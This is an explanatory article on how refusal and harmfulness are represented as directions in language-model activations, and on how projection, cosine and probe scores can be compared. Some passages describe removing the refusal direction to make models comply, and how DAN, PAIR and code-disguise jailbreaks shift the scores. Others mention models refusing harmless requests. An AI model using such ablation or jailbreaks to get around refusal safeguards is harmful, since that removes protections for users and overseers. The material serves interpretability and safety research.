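# Measuring how strongly a language model represents refusal and harmfulness, and when the measurements can be compared

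## What is being measured: activations, directions and two different signals

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' requests and to refuse some of them. The simplest way to study refusal is to count how many harmful requests the model refuses. This gives only a yes or no for each reply, so it can't show how close the model came to refusing, or whether it represented a request as harmful but answered it anyway. To measure this, researchers take the numbers the model computes before it writes the first word of its reply and reduce them to a single score for each request. They have used such scores to explain why jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) work, and to screen requests before a model answers them.

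### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers usually a few thousand long, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that comes up often in this literature, has 32 of them; its 70B sibling has 80. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

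vector leaving the layer = vector entering the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token. Some papers record the value before a layer and others after it, so the same layer number can refer to points one layer apart. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's activation can carry information about everything before it but nothing after it. After the final layer, the model converts the activation of the prompt's last token into probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of the reply.

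In most current models a block works on a rescaled copy of the activation. The rescaling is layer normalisation. Its older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, left out the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Here n is the number of entries and gᵢ is the gain, a multiplier that the model learns for each entry in training. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) states that the original transformer used LayerNorm and that later models such as Llama use RMSNorm. It writes the formula with the vector's ordinary length in place of RMS(x), which changes the result only by a constant factor of √n.

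An activation with two entries, (3, 4), has an RMS of about 3.54, so with gains of 1 the block receives (0.85, 1.13). An activation ten times as long, (30, 40), gives the same result. The block therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length, while the residual stream keeps both. This means a score computed from the residual stream can depend on a length that the next block does not receive. If the second gain were 0.5, the block would receive (0.85, 0.57), which points in a different direction from the original activation. A reading point, the place where a researcher records an activation, therefore has to specify a layer, a token, and whether the recording comes before or after normalisation.

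The choice of token depends on the chat template, the fixed frame of special tokens that software wraps around each request to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In Llama 3, five tokens follow the request: an end-of-turn marker, a three-token header naming the assistant, and a blank line. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention carries information forward from the request. They are convenient for measurement because any difference between two activations at the same template token must come from what preceded it. At the last token of the request, some of the difference may come from the two requests ending in different words.

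### From two sets of prompts to one direction

The method that most of this work builds on comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Through each one they ran 128 harmful instructions, drawn from public test sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At each layer and each template token they averaged the activations within each set and subtracted:

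r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average, so r contains only their average difference. The length of r is the distance between the two means, and dividing r by that length gives a direction of length one. Researchers had already used the same subtraction to find directions for truth and for sentiment. The new parts were applying it to refusal and the method for choosing among the candidate directions.

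Arditi and colleagues had to choose one direction because the subtraction yields a candidate for every combination of layer and template token. Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens, has 160 candidates. They compared the candidates' effects on behaviour, using a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and looked for the direction whose suppression most reduced refusal. Adding the direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a candidate might represent only the opening word of a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

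The search selected quite different layers and token positions across models. For Llama 3 8B, it selected layer 12 of 32 and the fifth token from the end, which is the end-of-turn marker. For Llama 2 7B, it selected layer 14 of 32 and the last token. Among the biggest models, the direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The vectors called "the refusal direction" in two papers, or in two rows of one table, may well come from different tokens and layers.

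Across the 13 models, suppressing the chosen direction lowered refusal rates on harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction causally affects refusal, but it does not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their prompts could not separate these possibilities because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. For validation and testing, the group even filtered out prompts that seemed likely to break this pattern. Since harm and refusal varied together, subtracting the activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones captures both.

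The two are hard to tell apart from the model's output. In one of their examples, Gemma 7B, with the direction added, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the request register as harmful, or it may only have started a refusal, and the model then gave the sort of reason that refusals usually contain.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

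To separate the two signals, researchers need requests for which the signals differ, namely harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gathered both kinds for Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

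The investigation began with the unexpected finding that models refused harmful requests less often when the template tokens after the request were removed. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. This suggests that much of the refusal forms only once the model processes those tokens. The evidence is not conclusive by itself, because prompts without the closing template were also rare in training, and all three models still refused more than half the time.

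Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. Both tokens come late enough to carry information about the whole request. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered mostly lay near the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay near the harmless requests it answered, so the activations were grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, they were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

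They then computed a mean-difference direction at each of the two token positions. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean activation for refused requests minus the mean for accepted ones, at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted requests had an average of −0.14.

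Adding either direction to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse them. At the best layer, this happened 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction, so an ordinary refusal test could not distinguish the two. The group therefore designed the reply-inversion test, in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The refusal direction should make "No" more likely because it sounds like a refusal, while the harmfulness direction should make it less likely because "No" here means that the request is harmless.

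On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved Qwen2's replies from "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply as "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results on other models, but had to reword the question for each.

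Some of the contrast in this test could come from where the group intervened rather than which direction they used. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. That result fits their account of where refusal forms.

Later attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first run flipped 23%, but the effect disappeared in a stricter version that matched the size of the added vector and used a random direction as a control. The causal claim is therefore less well supported than the geometric one, at least for Llama.

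The geometric separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions has held up better, but it depends on where the directions are taken and which prompts they are built from. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from further downstream. When both directions were taken at the last instruction token, from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977 (after standardising each entry). Two directions built from nearly the same contrast at the same token will be similar even if they have different names.

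The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cosine between them through Llama 3.1 8B and found that it peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers. The 2024 search also found its refusal direction for the closely related Llama 3 8B at layer 12, at the token right after the instruction, so that direction may well contain a good deal of harmfulness.

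Models that no longer refuse provide further evidence that refusal and harmfulness are two different signals. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested small models from four families, including public variants whose makers had removed the refusal direction. Harmful prompts were as easy to detect in these variants as in the originals. The AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, changed by no more than 0.003.

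How well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts does not show which signal it represents. In the same study, two directions from the same layer, one from activations pooled over the prompt's tokens and the other from the last template token, were about 73° apart. Yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.91, even on the other's activations. A direction may also separate prompts by something other than their meaning. In one of Llorente-Saguer's datasets, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones typically did not, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly if the study had not removed it. The last instruction token, where harmfulness seems clearest, is the most vulnerable to this problem.

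Conclusions about a jailbreak can depend on whether one measures harmfulness or refusal. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that successful "DAN" prompts, which assign the model a persona, left the harmfulness score high and lowered the refusal score. PAIR, a method that rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness score and left the refusal score high. An attack that disguises the request as code lowered both. Someone who reported only "how strongly the model reacted" would therefore rank DAN and PAIR in opposite orders depending on which direction they used.

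### Four kinds of score and four comparisons

Researchers compute the final number from a direction, or from a set of labelled activations, in one of four ways. A projection is the dot product of the activation with the direction scaled to length one, and it measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A cosine score divides the projection by the length of the activation, so it depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. A probe logit is the output w·x + b of a linear classifier trained to tell the classes apart, before conversion to a probability. A normalised score expresses any of these relative to a reference, for example in units of the spread among harmless prompts.

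People may want to compare these numbers between prompts in the same model, or between layers. They may also compare checkpoints, which are versions of one model's weights saved before and after some training, to see whether the training weakened the signal. The most ambitious comparison is between different models, whose activations may not even have the same number of entries. Raw projections can mislead even in the simpler comparisons. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) points out that they mix the direction of an activation with its overall scale, which varies with the layer, the length of the prompt and the model family.

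## Computing a projection or a cosine score

A cosine score is a projection divided by the length of the activation, and that division can change which of two prompts scores higher. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots projections onto a refusal direction at layer 28, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses cosines at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B and at the fifth token from the end in Llama 3.1 8B.

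### The projection and its unit

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so r·x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ. To get a projection, one first divides the direction r by its own length, written ‖r‖:

projection(x) = r̂·x, where r̂ = r / ‖r‖

If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3. A negative projection means that the activation's component along r̂ points in the direction opposite to r̂.

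Anyone who skips the division and computes r·x gets the projection multiplied by ‖r‖. Within one model and layer this leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, but it changes the unit. The length of a mean-difference direction, which is the distance between the two class means, also equals the class gap in projection: the average projection of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. Writing μ for a class mean,

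r̂·μ(harmful) − r̂·μ(harmless) = r̂·r = ‖r‖²/‖r‖ = ‖r‖

Suppose that harmless prompts have an average projection of 4 and harmful prompts an average of 16. The direction, which is the difference between the two class means, then has length 12. Taking the dot product without dividing by that length would give averages of 48 and 192, with a gap of 144, which is 12 squared. If the true gap were twice as large in one layer as in another, it would therefore appear four times as large.

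The equality holds exactly only for the prompts used to compute r. Averages over a limited number of prompts contain noise, so r̂ points partly along that noise. For example, if activations have 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, the means of two sets of 128 prompts from the same class will lie about 8 apart (the square root of 4,096 × 2/128). On new prompts, the gap along r̂ would average zero. The class gap should therefore be measured on prompts that were not used to compute r̂.

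### Dividing by the length of the activation

The cosine score divides the dot product by both lengths:

cosine(x) = r·x / (‖r‖ ‖x‖) = projection(x) / ‖x‖

The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and changing the length of r doesn't affect it because ‖r‖ cancels. The activation (5, 0) from above has a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6. An activation ten times as long, (50, 0), has a projection of 30 and the same cosine.

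Now take two prompts from the model in the example:

| | Length of activation | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Prompt B | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |

B has the higher projection, but A has the higher cosine. The projection measures how far an activation has moved along the direction. By this measure, A lies halfway between the two class averages, and B lies close to the harmful one. The cosine measures the size of the component along the direction relative to the whole activation. Its square is the fraction of the activation's squared length that lies along the direction, which is 4% for A and 2.25% for B. B's cosine is lower only because the rest of its activation is about twice as long (99 against 49). A cosine can therefore fall from one prompt to the next while the component along the direction grows.

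The cosine is useful partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales a copy of the activation to a standard length before the next block receives it. If all the gains were 1, the block would receive a larger component along the direction from A than from B, even though the component in the residual stream is larger in B.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, give another reason to use cosines. They measured how well directions found by different methods detect concepts. For each direction, they took five sentences that expressed its concept and five neutral ones, kept the highest cosine in each sentence, averaged these within each group, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the averages. They show that with projections, the ratio would depend on the lengths of the activations. If the concept sentences produced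 activations twice as long at the same angles, the ratio of projections would double, while the ratio of cosines would stay the same. Each direction had its own test sentences, so they needed a score that differences in activation length could not affect.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses angles because they remove both the growth of activations through the layers and the intensity of a concept. It measures the angle between an activation and the main axis of variation (the first principal component) among 200 harmless prompts. In six small Qwen models, this angle separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUC of at least 0.937. A detector can perhaps do without intensity, but anyone measuring how strongly a model represents harmfulness wants to keep it. The cosine keeps some of it. If an activation's projection doubled from 10 to 20 and the rest of the activation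 stayed the same, its cosine would rise from 0.20 to 0.38.

A principal component has no natural sign, and flipping it reverses which prompts make the larger angle with it. In the study, harmful prompts made a larger angle with the principal component than harmless ones in Qwen3.5 0.8B (about 1.80 against 1.17 radians) and a smaller one in Qwen2.5 0.5B (1.34 against 1.82). Llorente-Saguer treats this as a difference between model families, but it may only reflect a flipped axis, which would turn an angle of 1.80 into 1.34. A mean-difference direction avoids this ambiguity because the order of subtraction sets its sign.

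### Why zero does not mean "no refusal"

A projection of zero means only that the activation, measured from the zero vector, is perpendicular to the direction. Nothing in a model's training ties the zero vector to the absence of refusal. In the example, the average harmless prompt has a projection of 4, but the averages could just as well have been −30 for harmless prompts and −18 for harmful ones. The gap would still be 12, and nearly every harmful prompt would have a negative projection.

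Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, built a method around this point. A linear function is always zero at the zero vector, whereas an affine function adds a constant, so its zero can lie elsewhere. They argue that the zero vector is a poor default because a behaviour's typical level is seldom "none", and because typical activations lie far from zero. They measure from a reference activation v₀ instead:

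α = r·(x − v₀) / ‖r‖²

If v₀ is the harmless mean, the average harmless prompt scores 0, and dividing by ‖r‖² gives the average harmful prompt a score of 1. Before this division, A is 6 units above the harmless average along the direction, and B is 11 units above it.

Tests by Marshall and colleagues suggest that the choice of zero point can also affect the model's output. In a recurrent model called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, setting the component along the refusal direction to zero produced gibberish, while setting it to its average on harmless prompts left the text coherent. Arditi and colleagues had set the same component to zero in 13 transformer models without such damage, so the distance between zero and the normal range seems to vary from model to model. Even with the harmless average as the reference point, the score does not fully account for refusal. When Marshall and colleagues gave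 harmful and harmless prompts the same value of α in Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates became nearly equal only at values somewhat below 0 or above 1.

A large part of the offset is common to all prompts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation as

x = αf + b + v

where f is the direction of interest, α is its strength, b is a vector shared by all activations, and v is everything else. To show how much b can hide, they averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the vocabulary items that best matched each average. All three lists were the same and began with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical".

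Subtracting the means cancels most of b from a mean-difference direction. The activation being scored still contains b, so every projection at a given reading point includes the same constant, r̂·b.

Because the scores have no meaningful zero, they need a baseline, and a set of harmless prompts gives a better one than the level expected by chance. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that a random vector with 5,120 entries has an expected absolute cosine of about 0.011 with any fixed direction. That baseline suits the paper's purpose of comparing individual neurons' weights with a refusal direction, but it is far too low for activations. A harmless prompt whose activation has the average projection of 4 and a length of 50 would have a cosine of 0.08, about seven times the chance level.

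### What centring changes

Centring means subtracting a mean activation from every activation before computing the score. For a projection, this shifts every prompt's score by the same constant, which changes where zero falls but not the gaps between scores or their ranking.

Subtracting a mean activation can change the ranking by cosine, because it changes each activation's length as well as its projection. Suppose activation A has a projection of 10 and B has a projection of 15, but A has the higher cosine because B is longer. If the mean comes from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and has a projection of 10, subtracting it leaves A with a projection of 0 and a cosine of 0. B is left with a projection of 5 and therefore a positive cosine, so it now ranks above A. Subtracting the harmless mean instead gives projections of 6 and 11, and the ranking then depends on the new lengths,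 which can't be calculated from the old lengths alone. Anyone who reports a centred cosine therefore has to specify which prompts went into the mean, and in what proportions.

The shared mean is often large enough for this to matter. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each vocabulary item, then took the mean of those averages. The length of this overall mean grew about elevenfold through GPT-2 (from 35 to 379) and about seventeenfold through Gemma 2 (from 25 to 424). At GPT-2's last layer, the distance between a single vocabulary item's average and the overall mean was typically only 0.3 times the overall mean's length.

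Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare the effect to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. They grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia 160M, a small research model, and found that the mean cosine between group centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. They conclude that cosines are a valid measure only on centred data. The problem is more severe in their case than in a refusal score that uses a mean-difference direction, because both of the vectors they compare contain the shared mean, while in the refusal score only the activation does.

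Centring doesn't always improve a measurement. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's activations for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group where it was tried. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise 30 personas from activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, comparing whole activations by cosine reached an AUC of 0.771, against 0.972 for a linear classifier. Centring changed the cosine result by less than 0.005, so the shared mean was evidently not the reason for the lower score.

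Centring can also produce a pattern that looks like a discovery. Subtracting the midpoint of any two class means makes them point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that the average cosine between K centred class means of equal length is always −1/(K − 1), and withdraws a conclusion from its own earlier report for this reason. Centring alone may therefore explain a finding that harmful and harmless prompts "point in opposite directions" after centring.

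### When a few coordinates dominate

The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, r̂ᵢxᵢ/‖x‖. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to find which coordinates determine the cosine between two activations. In two layers of XLNet, an older language model whose activations have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were generally not the ones that most influenced the model's output.

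Newer models have even larger entries. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector, found entries of 2,622 in Llama 2 7B, where the median size was 0.2. These large entries appear in the same few coordinates regardless of the input, but only at certain tokens. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In some other models, such as Mistral 7B, they also appear at commas and at words like "and". Replacing the entries with their average values left performance almost unchanged, while replacing them with zero ruined it, so they seem to work as constants the model depends on. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive, and traces their appearance to a single entry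 in the input to one feed-forward block.

One such entry affects both scores. If the other 4,095 entries all had the median size of 0.2, their combined length would be about 13, so nearly all of the activation's length would come from one coordinate. A projection of 16 would then give a cosine of only 0.006. If r̂ is just 0.01 in that coordinate, the entry also adds 26 to the projection, more than twice the class gap in the example.

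Punctuation can cause this at the last token of the instruction, where researchers often measure harmfulness. If a request to Llama 2 7B ends in a full stop and the prompt contains no earlier full stop or line break, the huge entry falls on that last token. If harmful prompts end this way more often than harmless ones, r also includes this difference and may mostly detect full stops.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung hold that centring, or subtracting the mean, is enough, and that rescaling gives the coordinate axes an importance they do not have. Centring would suffice if the huge entries were constant, but in Llama 2 7B the largest has a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. If each of the other entries varied by 0.5,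 about the figure Sun and colleagues report for more ordinary entries, their combined length would be about 32. Even after centring, then, the one coordinate would usually outweigh the rest. The objection about axes is also weaker than it looks, because the huge entries occur at fixed coordinates. The simplest precaution is to choose a token that does not carry them, and to check by listing the largest entries at the reading point. The same problem affects cosines between two models' directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model pair when the coordinates were left unscaled.

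### Zhao's cluster score

Zhao and colleagues used a variant that compares an activation with two class means. One is the mean for harmful requests that the model refused, the other the mean for harmless requests that it accepted:

s(x) = cos(x, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(x, μ(accepted harmless))

A positive score means that the activation makes a smaller angle with the first mean than with the second. The group used the sign of this score, at each of their two token positions, to decide which set of requests a harmful request that the model answered was closer to.

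The cluster score is closely related to the ordinary cosine score. Both of its terms divide by ‖x‖, so one can scale each class mean to length one, subtract, and take a single dot product:

s(x) = x·(μ̂(refused harmful) − μ̂(accepted harmless)) / ‖x‖

This score is the cosine between x and the difference of the two scaled means, multiplied by the length of that difference. If the two means have the same length before scaling, this difference has the same direction as the mean difference for these two classes, so both scores rank prompts identically.

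Because of the shared mean, almost any activation has a sizeable cosine with either class mean. Subtracting one cosine from the other removes most of this shared part, which makes zero more meaningful than it is for a single cosine. A score of zero means the activation is at equal angles to both class means. Zhao's group used zero as the threshold, but noted that the best threshold may lie elsewhere because the clusters probably overlap.

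The shared mean still affects the size of the score. Suppose the harmless mean in the running example has length 60. The harmful mean, 12 units further along the direction, has length about 62, and the cosine between the two means is 0.981. An activation at the harmful mean scores only +0.019, and one at the harmless mean scores −0.019. With a longer shared mean and the same class gap of 12, both scores would be closer to zero.

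## Reading the output of a trained probe

Projections and cosine scores both use the difference between class means as their direction. A probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations, and its training also sets the scale of its output. Two probes can therefore rank every prompt identically even if their scores differ by a factor of five.

### The logit and the distance from the boundary

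Most probes in this literature are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, the intercept. It then converts this sum, the logit, into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

logit(x) = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Solving the second equation for the logit gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Each one-unit increase in the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

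The activations with a logit of exactly 0 form the boundary between the two classes. To find how far an activation lies from the boundary, one divides its logit by the length of w:

distance(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = ŵ·x + b/‖w‖

The right-hand side is a projection onto the probe's direction ŵ plus a constant, so the distance is in the same units as a projection. The logit is this distance multiplied by ‖w‖.

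In the running example, harmless prompts have an average projection of 4 and harmful prompts an average of 16. Suppose that the projections in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Two probes both point along r̂ and put the boundary at 10, halfway between the averages, but one has a weight vector five times as long:

| | Probe 1: ‖w‖ = 0.2, b = −2 | Probe 2: ‖w‖ = 1, b = −10 |
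|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | −1.2 (23%) | −6 (0.2%) |
| Prompt B, with projection 15 | 1 (73%) | 5 (99.3%) |
| Average harmful prompt | 1.2 (77%) | 6 (99.8%) |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The average harmful prompt lies 6 units from the boundary for both probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the formula behind the last row. For bell-shaped scores, the AUC depends only on the separation d′, which is the gap between the classes divided by the spread within a class. Making w five times as long multiplies both the gap and the spread by five, so d′ stays at 3. The AUC therefore doesn't measure the size of the logits.

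### What sets the length of w

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The loss for each prompt is −ln of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Researchers usually add a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², known as L2 regularisation. In the software library scikit-learn, a smaller value of the setting C means a stronger penalty. A stronger penalty shortens w, which moves the logits towards 0 and, as *MARS* (2026) notes, the probabilities towards 50%.

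This can happen with almost no change in AUC. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied C from 0.001 to 10 for a probe that detects hallucinations, and the AUC changed by at most 0.8%. Removing the penalty doesn't recover the "true" logits either, because the penalty also makes the fitted direction more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that with weaker regularisation, the direction varied more from one training sample to the next.

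The same C also constrains probes to different degrees in different models and layers. If activations vary k times as much, a weight vector 1/k as long produces the same logits, and its penalty is k² times smaller. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance of a coordinate within a class at a middle layer was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. With raw activations, a penalty that strongly constrains a probe on the Llama model would hardly affect one on the Gemma model. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) handles the same problem across layers by setting each layer's penalty relative to the size of its activations. Its probes, which predict a count from the activations, were most accurate with a weight vector of length 2,341. Without a penalty, the length rose to 3,440 and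 the accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.3%.

Without a penalty, w may have no final length. If a boundary separates the training classes perfectly, multiplying w and b by five lowers the loss on every training prompt. For a prompt 6 units from the boundary, the loss falls from 0.26 under Probe 1 to 0.002 under Probe 2, and a longer w would lower it further. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when ordinary gradient descent trains such a probe, the length of w grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A million steps therefore give a vector about twice as long as a thousand steps do, and the size of a logit mostly depends on when training stopped. They also proved that the direction of w slowly converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training prompts.

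Probes usually separate their training activations perfectly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 256 points under almost any labelling, including a random one. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents harmfulness. It also means that only the penalty or the stopping point fixed the scale of the logits.

The intercept also depends on the class balance of the training set. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds equal the evidence from the activation plus the log of the ratio between the class sizes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained a probe on 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, and ln(147/402) is about −1.0. An activation equally typical of both classes should therefore get a logit near −1.0 from this probe, or a 27% probability of refusal, whereas training on balanced classes would give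 0 and 50%. The shift doesn't affect how the probe ranks activations, but one has to subtract it before comparing logits from probes with different class balances.

### Calibration and its limits

A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the prompts it gives an 80% probability of being harmful are harmful. Neither probe in the table is well calibrated. For two bell curves whose means are 12 apart and whose standard deviations are both 4, the correct log-odds rise by 12/4² = 0.75 per unit of distance. Probe 1's log-odds rise by only 0.2 per unit, so its probabilities are too close to 50%. Probe 2's rise by 1, which puts its probabilities too far from 50%.

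Platt scaling corrects this by fitting two numbers, a and c, on labelled prompts outside the training set:

calibrated logit = a × logit + c

Temperature scaling only divides the logit by a constant T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling without the shift. Without a shift, it can't correct an intercept that is off because of class balance. Neither method changes the ranking of prompts, as long as a and T are positive. In the example, Platt scaling would give a = 3.75 for Probe 1 and a = 0.75 for Probe 2. Both probes would then assign the average harmful prompt a logit of 4.5, which is a probability of 98.9%.

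Calibration removes the effect of the arbitrary length of w, but the result measures how strongly the activation supports the label "harmful", not how far the activation has moved. If the standard deviation within each class halved to 2 and the class averages stayed the same, the correct logit of the average harmful prompt would rise from 4.5 to 18.

A probe's raw outputs can be poorly calibrated. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained logistic probes on four models to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*). The probes' AUC was 6 to 11 points higher than that of two simple measures of the models' own uncertainty, but their raw probabilities were severely miscalibrated.

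A calibration holds only for prompts like those that produced it, partly because the correct probability depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Suppose half of the calibration prompts were harmful, but only 1 in 100 requests in actual use is. The correct log-odds are then lower by ln 99, or about 4.6, so a calibrated logit of 4.5 corresponds to a probability of 48% instead of 98.9%. Anyone who knows the new share can calculate this difference and subtract it from the logit.

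There is no such simple correction when the prompts change. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold of a probe on Llama 2 7B to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. At that threshold, the probe flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that the same probes were better calibrated on some evaluation sets than on others, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) concludes that each dataset needs its own temperature. A calibrated probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the prompts used for calibration.

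### Standardised inputs

Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, using each coordinate's mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. The penalty then treats all coordinates alike, and the overall size of the activations no longer matters. But the learned weights β apply to the standardised activation z, and using them on raw activations would be a mistake. In *EmoRSS*, a method for reducing unnecessary refusals of emotional requests, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the conversion by writing out z:

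β·z + c = Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + c = Σ (βᵢ/sᵢ)xᵢ + constant

The raw weight for each coordinate is therefore wᵢ = βᵢ/sᵢ, and the raw intercept is b = c − w·m. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the probe's direction, while subtracting the mean only shifts its boundary. Miao and colleagues normalised the converted w, used it as a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and expressed projections onto it in units of the projections' spread.

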